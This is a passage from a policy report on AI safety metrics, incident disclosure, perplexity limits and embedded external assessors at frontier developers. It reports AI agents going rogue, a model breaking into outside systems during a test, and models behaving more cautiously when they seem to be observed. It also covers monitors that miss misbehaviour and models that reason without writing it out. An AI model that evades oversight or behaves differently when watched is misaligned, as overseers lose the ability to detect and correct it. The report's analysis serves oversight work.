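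Ratings combine many such measures into one score, and raters disagree about what good performance is. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores of six ESG rating firms and found an average correlation of 0.54. Differences in weighting explained only about 6% of the disagreement. More than half came from measuring the same thing differently, as when one firm judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.

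The choice of rating can change what researchers conclude. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) studied 200 large European companies in high-emission industries. They measured greenwashing as the gap between a company's score for climate disclosure and its actual emissions relative to its size. Companies in flagship stock market indices had wider gaps when the researchers used CDP's climate score, but that difference disappeared when they used a rating from the data company LSEG for the same companies. Companies using more renewable energy had narrower gaps with either rating. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki evaluated 421 versions of their model before settling on one, so some of their other findings may be flukes, but the effect of changing the rating is hard to dismiss.

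An AI safety score would probably have the same trouble, since people disagree even more about what safe development is than about what a clean company is. Enel's target worked better because it was for a single physical quantity, which a power company can calculate fairly exactly from the fuel it burns.

### Why catastrophes cannot be counted

The most important outcome in AI safety is the absence of a catastrophe. If each of a developer's model releases has probability p of causing one, the chance that ten releases cause none is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. Ten releases without a catastrophe therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per release is below about 26%.

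| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest risk per release consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer would need about 3,000 clean releases to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, which would take 300 years at ten releases a year.

The calculation also assumes that releases are alike and independent, which favors the developer. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a clean record with weak models is weak evidence about a strong one. And if all the models rely on the same monitoring software, they may share a flaw that ten clean releases would not reveal, because only a more capable model could exploit it.

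Pooling several companies' records helps a little. Ten clean releases from each of six developers would lower the bound to about 5%, but that bound would apply only to the average developer, and a metric is supposed to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

Outcome metrics could work better for less serious harms. Over a billion people use AI systems, so if one conversation in a million leaks somebody's private data, there will soon be enough cases to measure. A developer could reasonably pay a penalty linked to that rate. It is much less certain that a developer that prevents leaks also prevents catastrophes.

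### What 19 published incidents can tell outsiders

Aviation deals with rare disasters partly by studying near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not. Suppose one in every thousand escapes by an AI model from its test environment would lead to a catastrophe. A developer that cut escapes from 40 a year to 20 would halve its risk of such a catastrophe, and the improvement would be visible within a year or two. This holds only if the ratio stays roughly constant, and it may not, because an escape by a much more capable model is more dangerous.

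The published evidence on such incidents comes mostly from the developers. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had misbehaved, most of them in May or June. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the six cases published in September were the first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues.

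Anthropic, by comparison, had reported four break-ins by its models as of September. The nearly fivefold difference doesn't measure how dangerous each company's agents were, because OpenAI's list covers a wider range of misbehaviour, and nobody outside knows how many incidents either company had, noticed or decided to publish.

In a hypothetical example, a careful developer has 20 incidents, notices 18 and publishes all 18. A careless developer has 100 incidents, notices 20 and publishes two. An index that ranked developers by how few incidents they published would put the careless one first.

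Suppose a regulator then charged $1 million for each published incident. The careful developer would pay $18 million and the careless one $2 million. Either could cut its bill by having fewer incidents, but it would be cheaper to search less thoroughly for them or publish fewer of them. The careful developer would have more to gain from doing so.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of October's cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. That delay is better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than the total of 19 is. Slow discovery and slow disclosure have different causes, however, so a useful report would give the dates when the incident happened, when staff noticed it, and when the company told the people it affected.

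A regulator could penalise developers that report incidents late or conceal them, and exempt those that report promptly. American aviation has done something similar since 1976. Pilots who break a rule by accident and report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them, can generally avoid a fine or suspension. For AI developers, the exemption should cover only the penalty for the mistake. The developer should remain liable to anyone it harmed, because otherwise it could cause serious harm and escape the consequences by reporting it.

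### Capability tests, repair times and break-ins

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get it to do something harmful, such as help design a biological weapon. The developer usually controls the questions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. If a high score would force the developer to add expensive safeguards, it benefits from putting little effort into the test. Holden Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic. A developer can get a lower score without lying if its staff stop looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

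A high score therefore deserves more trust than a low one, because correct answers to hard questions show that a model has the ability, while a model that fails may need only a better prompt. A high score can justify strict safeguards whoever ran the test, but a low score should count for much less unless someone with no stake in the result has tried seriously to raise it.

Repair time measures how long a developer takes to fix a fault after learning about it. The developer controls both dates when its own staff find the fault, but an outsider who reports one knows when the developer was told and can test later whether it has been fixed. Security researchers already use repair time with ordinary software, and many give a vendor 90 days to fix a fault before they publish it.

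A developer can still shorten the recorded time by:

- calling the fault intended behaviour;
- blocking the exact wording in the report while close variants still work;
- fixing many trivial faults quickly to bring down the average;
- making faults hard to report.

The first two are easy to expose if whoever reported the fault can test variants and publish the result. The last is a more serious problem, since half of the companies in the 2025 audit showed no sign of a bounty programme for AI flaws. A developer also should not be rewarded for the number of faults it fixes, because the Russian chemical plants illustrate what could go wrong.

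In a security test, hired attackers try to reach something valuable, such as a model's weights, within a fixed time and budget. A break-in proves there is a weakness, but a failed attempt shows only that one team could not get in within, say, three weeks. A hostile government would have far longer. The company normally hires the testers, decides which systems they may attack and keeps the report confidential. It can exclude its weakest systems, warn its staff or hire a cheaper team.

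But a developer has its own reasons to prevent the theft of its weights, just as chemical companies had to prevent explosions, so it may want an honest test of its security. A large public penalty for failing could spoil the test by giving the developer a reason to make it easy. The developer could safely publish how long the testers had, which systems were off limits and whether they got in, without describing the route.

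### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids many of these problems because every developer already calculates something like it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model reads text as a series of short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log p. The average over a long text is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

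Developers take the measurement after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. They later use reinforcement learning to reward the model for things like solving problems and writing working code.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for using perplexity as a measure and published the company's own figures (Pachocki, 2026). Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the advantages Pachocki saw: perplexity reflects a wide range of abilities in one number, does not hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and is available before the riskier stage of training begins.

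Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Without those details, outsiders could not tell whether a developer had broken the promise.

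Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures too, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as a limit.

First, it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports these figures for four older OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

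| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's explanation that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart.

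It is therefore uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the best downloadable models improved overall. If that held for the leading developers, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The plausible range for the 52% figure is wide, from 35% to 75%. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would also probably work harder on everything else.

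Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the pretraining loss look worse without weakening the finished product. They might change the last phase of pretraining or train the model on a slightly different objective. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so a worse figure would do the developer almost no harm. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

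A limit on perplexity works like a fine for good test scores. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, such a fine is useless when the agent can lower the score without effort, and would become useful only if somebody made cheating difficult. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the AI model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. They admit that even an honest auditor might struggle to say what counts as gaming, since developers have legitimate reasons to change their training methods.

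A broad capability score is harder to lower deliberately. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and that an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. The argument is convincing for coding or mathematics, which customers pay for, but it does not apply to knowledge of biological weapons, because a developer loses no honest customers by scoring badly on that.

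The third objection is that a limit would lead developers to build smaller pretrained models and put them through more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is often less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to seek points by bad means. This is the multitask problem again, because developers would shift effort from the part of training that the limit measures to the part it doesn't.

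Kaplan's evidence is thin. On Anthropic's automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the scores of four recent models improved steadily with the strength of their pretraining, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the test. Stronger pretraining may also add risk, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

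Some of the criticism applies to a cruder rule than the one Pachocki proposed, since Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside perplexity and acknowledged that neglecting later training was a weakness. Kaplan also wants to keep perplexity as an early warning. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree mainly about which measurement should be grounds for stopping a developer. Larsen and colleagues would accept even the cruder rule as a starting point that developers could amend, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry that companies would keep inventing better training methods while the limit was in force and then advance rapidly when it ended.

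Comparing companies would take more work because OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026), while Anthropic used its own data and units. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared text. Ivanov found that it made little difference whether the text was code or web pages, which supports their view.

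A measure can also become unreliable without any cheating. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify the most advanced models partly by whether training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer calculations than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better training methods had made the threshold a poor guide to capability.

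Perplexity, the capability index and the amount of computation all measure how powerful a model is, not how safe it is. Two models with the same score could have very different safeguards. A capability limit can be worthwhile because, like a speed limit, it reduces the harm from carelessness. But a reckless developer could also stay below the limit, so doing so does not show that a model is safe.

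### Which metrics could carry a penalty

A metric can support a large reward or penalty if an outsider produces the data and the easiest way to improve the number is to improve safety. Few candidate metrics meet both conditions.

| Metric | Reasonable use |
|---|---|
| Harm that a victim or investigator can establish, such as a break-in by an agent | Strong penalty |
| Concealing a serious incident, or reporting it after a fixed deadline | Strong penalty, if an outsider can inspect the company's records |
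| Time to fix faults that outsiders report | Moderate penalty, if the outsider can retest |
| High score on a dangerous-capability test | Compulsory safeguards |
| Low score on the developer's own test | Information only |
| Broad capability index | A limit, if outsiders run the tests on unreleased models too |
| Perplexity | Early warning |
| Security test results | Information only, with a duty to fix what the testers find |
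| Number of self-reported incidents | Information only |
| Years without a catastrophe | Almost no use |

The condition about unreleased models matters because developers keep their strongest systems inside the company for months. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, almost seven points above its best released model. An index that covers only public models would omit the systems most likely to speed up AI research.

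Promises about time have the same problem. At the end of November, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is precise, but outsiders never knew the original start date, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic kept its word.

The strong penalties in the table mostly concern ordinary harms, so they could divert staff from work that no metric covers. If the same specialists prevent data leaks and study how a future model might escape control, a heavy fine for leaks will make them spend more of their time on preventing leaks. A regulator could reduce that risk by keeping the fines moderate or by requiring a separate team for the unmeasured work. Somebody with access to the company would still have to judge whether that team was useful.

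## Would independent assurance work for frontier AI?

A cement company reports that it emitted 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide last year and hires an accounting firm to check the figure. Before the firm checks any fuel bills, it needs to know which plants the company counted and which rules it followed, because the company could honestly report very different totals under different rules. Outside assessors now work in AI developers' offices and check their safety claims, but nobody has yet written equivalent rules for those claims.

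### How an assurance engagement works

The accounting firm's work has four steps:

1. The company makes a claim, such as "we emitted 2 million tonnes".
2. The firm makes sure that there are suitable criteria for judging the claim, such as a published standard for counting greenhouse gases. If there are none, it should decline the work.
3. The firm gathers evidence. It compares fuel invoices with the reported totals, visits plants and repeats calculations, mostly where it thinks mistakes are likely.
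4. It gives a conclusion at a stated level of confidence.

With reasonable assurance, the firm gives its opinion that the figure is correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, it states only that it found nothing to suggest the figure is materially wrong. Limited assurance costs less because the firm does less work, often little more than questioning staff and looking for odd patterns, such as emissions that fell while fuel purchases rose. An error is material if it could change a reader's decision. A 1% error in the cement company's total probably would not matter to a reader, but one unreported break-in by an AI model might.

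The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published a standard for this work, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. It covers both levels of assurance and applies to reports on periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, although assurers may use it earlier. For a company whose financial year starts in January, it would first apply to the 2027 report, which will appear in 2028. It is therefore too early to know whether the standard improves sustainability reports.

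Older forms of assurance have a fairly good record. Robyn Moroney, Carolyn Windsor and Yong Ting Aw (2012), in *Evidence of assurance enhancing the quality of voluntary environmental disclosures*, found that Australian companies with assurance published better environmental information than those without it. Brian Ballou and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality*, found that companies with assurance were more likely to restate figures from earlier reports, which suggests that assurers were finding mistakes. But the companies chose whether to buy assurance, and those with careful records had less to fear from it. Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, who remeasured pollution, neither team remeasured what the companies had reported.

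### Does AI safety have criteria yet?

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims that an outsider can address one by one, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. But it calls some other dangers "somewhat unlikely". One assurer might take that to mean a chance below 40% and another a chance below 20%, so they could agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

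In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. Developers rarely make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may also do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game such tests.

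This is a convincing objection to assurance on the most important claims. Other claims are much easier to judge.

| Claim by a developer | Possible criteria | Could an assurer check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran every test in our framework before release" | The list of tests and the release date | Yes, with access to the records |
| "We have disclosed every break-in by our models" | An agreed definition of a break-in and a list of logs to search | Mostly |
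| "Our model scored below the limit on a biology test" | Fixed questions, tools and number of attempts | Yes, but the low score may reflect weak testing |
| "The risk of a catastrophe from misalignment is low" | None that experts agree on | No |

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries, proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific claims developers make about safety. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's current work with OpenAI, which examines whether models attempt to subvert OpenAI when its own staff use them, and whether tests can provoke such attempts. One clear case would refute a claim that models never do this in staff use. Whether tests can provoke an attempt depends on how hard the testers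 try, so OpenAI and Apollo could agree in advance on the budget, tools and methods that would count as a serious effort.

Common criteria could also come from repeating the same procedure at several companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this with four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so readers could eventually compare one year with the next. But METR could disclose private information only with the developers' approval.

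### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A developer can already obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It works much like ISO 14001, except that the procedures concern the risks and effects of AI systems. The developer chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate for a cloud product may not apply to the team training the next model.

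Anthropic holds a certificate, and Google and Microsoft have announced certificates for some of their AI services. On its *voluntary commitments* page, Anthropic describes such certification as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That description is a little generous, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows a set procedure for assessing risks without finding out whether the assessments are right.

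Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. A year later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test, one of four break-ins Anthropic later disclosed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An auditor could have issued the certificate without checking whether any particular test was cut off from the internet. The break-in does not show that the certificate was undeserved, since no management system prevents every mistake.

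ISO 14001 reduced pollution only slightly, if at all, and there is no obvious reason to expect more from ISO/IEC 42001. But its procedures do produce records, which would help anyone who later tried to provide assurance.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The arrangements that began in late 2026 go much further than a management certificate. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

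A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies how AI models work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail, so they can be compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

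| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each member of the team |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | For six weeks, a handful of models and a selection of tests, transcripts and safety documents |
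| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay | METR published its assessment of October on 5 November | OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for a delay |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |

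The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because those models often include a developer's most capable systems. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them, but the public will not.

METR and Transluce are both allowed to tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also list the access it asked for and did not get. These rights make it harder for a company to hide bad news by acting as if it had nothing to report, as companies do in Dye's model, because the assessor can reveal that the company withheld relevant evidence. Readers still won't know whether that evidence was bad.

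Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. If Chiodo is right, the rule restricts publication of some of Apollo's best evidence. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

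METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's Sam Altman to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The terms support this, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. But Anthropic also gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

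One of these other evaluators is the consulting company Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it has more than one commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating. Anthropic acknowledged the payment problem in the same announcement, saying pooled or government money would be better but neither existed yet.

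METR depends much less on Anthropic's money, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still not independent, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiner for writing a harsh report.

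### What METR found

METR published a harsh report even though it worked under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the report or redact any of it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They had only the internal version of the August report to work from. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to only minor changes.

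Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

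By the standards of an assurance engagement, this verdict was weaker than even limited assurance. An assurer who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. A best guess is still useful if readers know how much to rely on it. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the risk was really high, and that reviewers would detect a high risk 50% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they found no high risk, the chance would fall only to about 5%. With a 90% detection rate, it would fall to about 1%.

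The withheld examples are good evidence that access matters, because someone who carefully read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. But the public still cannot see those examples.

METR's next assessment of Anthropic, in November, relied on much more private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An accompanying METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors.

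The deeper access therefore helped METR more than it helped everyone else. Relying on METR's judgement is probably better than relying on Anthropic's, but it is not the same as checking the evidence. METR also explained that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have read it differently.

### The Gujarat reform, part by part

None of the four changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest is yet a regular part of frontier AI.

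| Change in Gujarat | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Could developers copy it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Developers choose their assessors | Partly, because a developer could reject the result |
| A flat fee from a central pool | Each arrangement has its own funding | Yes |
| Backchecks by a second team | No regular backchecks | Yes, for tests and logs |
| Higher pay for accuracy | No such payments | Only for results that someone can repeat |

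The pool would be the simplest to copy. Anthropic is right that none exists, but the six companies that signed the White House accord could create one without waiting for a government. If each contributed $25 million a year, the pool would have $150 million, about twice what METR raised in six months. Assessors would no longer depend on a fee from the company they were judging, although they might still worry about upsetting all six.

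Random assignment would need to account for expertise, since a biosecurity group may not be qualified to check for hidden misalignment. Somebody would have to list the qualified assessors for each subject and pick at random from that list. Assessors would also need to stay with a developer for two or three years before moving on, to have time to get to know it. Developers could agree to all this voluntarily, but the agreement would be weakest when a developer most wanted to avoid a particular assessor.

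An industry standards body could run the pool, the lottery and the backchecks. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that examines American brokers and charges them for it.

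FINRA has powers that developers could not easily create by agreement. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator supervises it. Without comparable powers, a body for AI developers would be closer to the chemical industry's association in the early years of Responsible Care. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do without measurement standards, mandatory fixes and clear responsibilities.

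A public authority is therefore needed to make every developer take part, stop developers from removing assessors, and act on bad results, as the Gujarat regulator could. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### What a backcheck would look like

A second AI assessor could repeat a random fifth of the first assessor's tests, as the Gujarat backchecks did with pollution readings. Neither the developer nor the first assessor would know in advance which tests would be repeated.

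The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested, along with the harness, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has warned that a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, EconoTimes reports. If the second team used a different harness, nobody could tell whether a different result came from the harness or from the first team's mistake.

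Even identical tests can give different results, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, and two teams make 100 attempts each. Their results will quite often differ by 10 percentage points by chance, so only a gap above about 13 points should be suspicious. With 1,000 attempts each, a gap above about 4 points would be suspicious. The teams therefore need to agree on the number of attempts before they start.

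A backcheck could also cover a developer's logs. The second team would read a random sample of records of what AI agents had done inside the company and compare its findings with the alarms from the developer's monitoring software. Serious misbehaviour is rare, so a small sample might contain none. The team could therefore plant known examples of misbehaviour in the logs and count how many the monitors caught. METR and OpenAI have already run a related exercise, in which METR tested how well the company's monitors held up.

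Anthropic had a backcheck almost by accident. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the first search had missed, with a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Staff discovered the gap before METR had examined the missing set, simply because they had to prepare transcripts for someone else.

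The share of tests that the second team repeats also matters. In the earlier example of a developer choosing between two promises, testing cost 3, and skipping the tests carried a 10% chance of a penalty of 10. If a separate backcheck had a 20% chance of exposing the skipped tests, the total chance of getting caught would rise to 28% and the expected penalty to 2.8, so skipping would still be slightly cheaper. If the backcheck had a 25% chance, the expected penalty would be 3.25 and the developer would run the tests. With a higher penalty, less frequent backchecks would be enough.

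Backchecks cannot settle whether the risk of a catastrophe is low, because a second team cannot sample that risk as it can sample a chimney's emissions. Two teams could study the same private evidence and write down their conclusions separately. If they disagreed, it would be unclear who was right, but readers would learn that the first team's conclusion was less certain than it seemed. Paying assessors for accuracy would work for repeatable tests but not for their overall judgement of risk, which cannot be checked against a measurement.

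### Too few auditors and methods that lag behind

Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every kind of role in the development team. No independent organisation has nearly that many experts, and AI developers can usually pay such experts more. The accord gives six companies until 31 December to hire an auditor, and METR already works with two of the leading signatories.

Sampling makes the shortage less severe. Suppose a developer misreports 5 of its 50 test results and a second team repeats 10 of the tests, chosen at random. The team has a 69% chance of finding at least one false result. If the developer misreports only one result, the chance is 20%. A small team can therefore deter widespread cheating without checking everything, but it will often miss a single important lie. It should therefore always repeat the few tests on which a release depends.

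Elon Musk has suggested that developers test each other's models, which would provide another source of expertise. A rival's staff would be well qualified and, at first, have little reason to be lenient. But they would have a reason to exaggerate problems, they could learn valuable secrets, and companies that tested each other every year might start to be lenient in exchange for the same treatment.

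Assessment methods are a harder problem. Krywko describes research by Transluce, published in August, which found that models behave differently depending on who they seem to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at an AI developer. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning does not. An assessor inside a developer's office may therefore see better behaviour than customers do.

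Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it shows no sign of detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this cannot reveal a new problem before it occurs. Both are right, so an assessor would need records of ordinary use to find present misbehaviour and tests designed to look for future misbehaviour.

Placing assessors inside the company helps with some of this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded assessors can examine training records and models that only staff use. They still cannot test reliably for hidden misalignment, because no reliable test exists yet. Assurance on factual claims, such as which tests a developer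 ran and when, does not require one.

### Security and false comfort

Every outsider with access to a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Outsiders can also cause accidents. All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

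The risk is smaller if assessors work on the developer's premises and equipment, as both companies have arranged, because fewer copies of the data exist elsewhere. Assessors rarely need the model weights, which would be the most valuable thing to steal, and when they do need them to reproduce a test, they could use them on the developer's computers. Security is therefore a much better reason to control where assessors work than to withhold evidence from them.

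False comfort is harder to prevent. A developer could truthfully advertise that METR agreed its risk was low and leave out nearly everything else in the October review. Customers would probably be more reassured than the review justifies.

Assessors could reduce the problem by stating their conclusions in standard terms, much as accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Each conclusion would state what the assessors examined, what they requested but did not receive, and how likely they would have been to notice a serious problem. Their contracts could also forbid a developer from quoting the favourable part of a conclusion without the rest. Neither step needs a new law, and a developer that refused these terms would give the public a reason to doubt its assessment.

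## Would legal rules on claims work for frontier AI?

Since 27 September 2026, EU law has barred companies from telling consumers that a product is "eco-friendly" unless they can back up the claim. A company that advertises itself as "carbon neutral by 2030" must have a plan that outsiders can check. No such rule covers a developer's claim that it devotes "sufficient resources" to AI safety. California requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them choose most of the content.

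### Green claims in European and American law

The EU rules come from Directive 2024/825. It entered into force in March 2024, but member states had until September 2026 to apply it, according to Bird & Bird's *Directive to empower consumers for the green transition* (2024). A company that makes claims about the future needs "clear, objective, publicly available and verifiable commitments" in a detailed and realistic plan, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Directive (EU) 2024/825 on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition* (2024). The plan must have measurable targets with deadlines, and an independent expert must check it regularly and make the findings available to consumers.

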